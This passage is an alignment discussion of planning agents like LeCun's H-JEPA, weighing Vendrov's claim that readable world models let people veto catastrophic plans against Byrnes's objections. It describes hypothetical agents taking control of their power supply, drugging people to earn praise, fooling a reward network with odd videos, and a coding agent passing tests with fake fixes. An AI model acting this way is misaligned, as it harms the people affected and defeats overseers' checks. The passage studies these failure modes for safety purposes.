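Ivan Vendrov gives the argument for this in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. Because the agent chooses an action for its predicted result, people who can read the world model can see why it chose the action and, before the agent acts, reject any plan that leads to a catastrophic state. Vendrov thinks this would be much easier than reading intentions from a policy network, provided training keeps the model separate from the actor. If developers train all the modules together, the world model might start to contain a policy of its own.

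In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes replies that such a planner could be more dangerous. LeCun suggests hard-wired costs for things like hunger and pain. If a low battery adds to the agent's cost and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, taking control of its power supply becomes a good plan. LeCun also suggests drives that reward the agent for human joy and praise but gives few details, so Byrnes assumes a network trained on human ratings of video frames and then frozen. An agent with this objective might drug people so that they praise it, or make videos with odd textures that cause the network to give a high score.

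Search makes such flaws more likely to matter. Suppose the cost module badly underestimates the harm of one plan in a million. An agent that writes out three plans will almost never include one of these. An agent that searches ten million will find about ten, and it will favour them because their predicted cost is so low. A more accurate world model doesn't help, because the error is in the cost module.

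*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture, so the objection may not apply to every version. But Vendrov's point doesn't answer the objection. Being able to read a plan helps people reject it if they recognize the harm, whereas Byrnes is asking what would stop the agent from preferring harmful plans. Dalrymple and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, after which it has no reason to keep optimizing. Their checker also shouldn't simply use the agent's world model, because a plan that exploits an error in that model would then pass the check.

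### Exploration without known right answers

Byrnes also questions whether the distinction between model-based and model-free is the right one for predicting what an agent will do. In a forum discussion, he says that in typical reinforcement learning, some outputs are better than others, nobody can say even afterwards what a particular output should have been, and so the system has to explore. Both model-based and model-free methods fit this description, but pretraining doesn't, because the text supplies the right next token every time.

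Byrnes argues that exploration without known answers makes a system's outputs harder to predict. A pretrained language model will probably continue an ordinary piece of internet text in an ordinary way. But hardly anyone can guess what AlphaZero will play in a complicated position, even though its model of the game is exact and public.

The same model-free policy-gradient method can train an agent to imitate people or to find its own solutions, depending on the reward. If developers rewarded the example agent for matching an engineer's recorded command at every step, it would learn to imitate the engineer. But its actual reward depends only on whether the tests pass, so it can find repairs that no engineer would have thought of, including fake ones that pass the tests without fixing the code.

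We can predict the result of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, as when we expect AlphaZero to beat a human opponent but don't know which moves it will make. For the example agent, though, a prediction that the tests will pass leaves out much of what its users care about, such as whether the program works and what else the agent changed. A checker with a separate model can look for those effects without having predicted the action. But if that model is a learned simulator, it is most likely to be wrong about unusual actions, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that learned models are often confident even in such cases.
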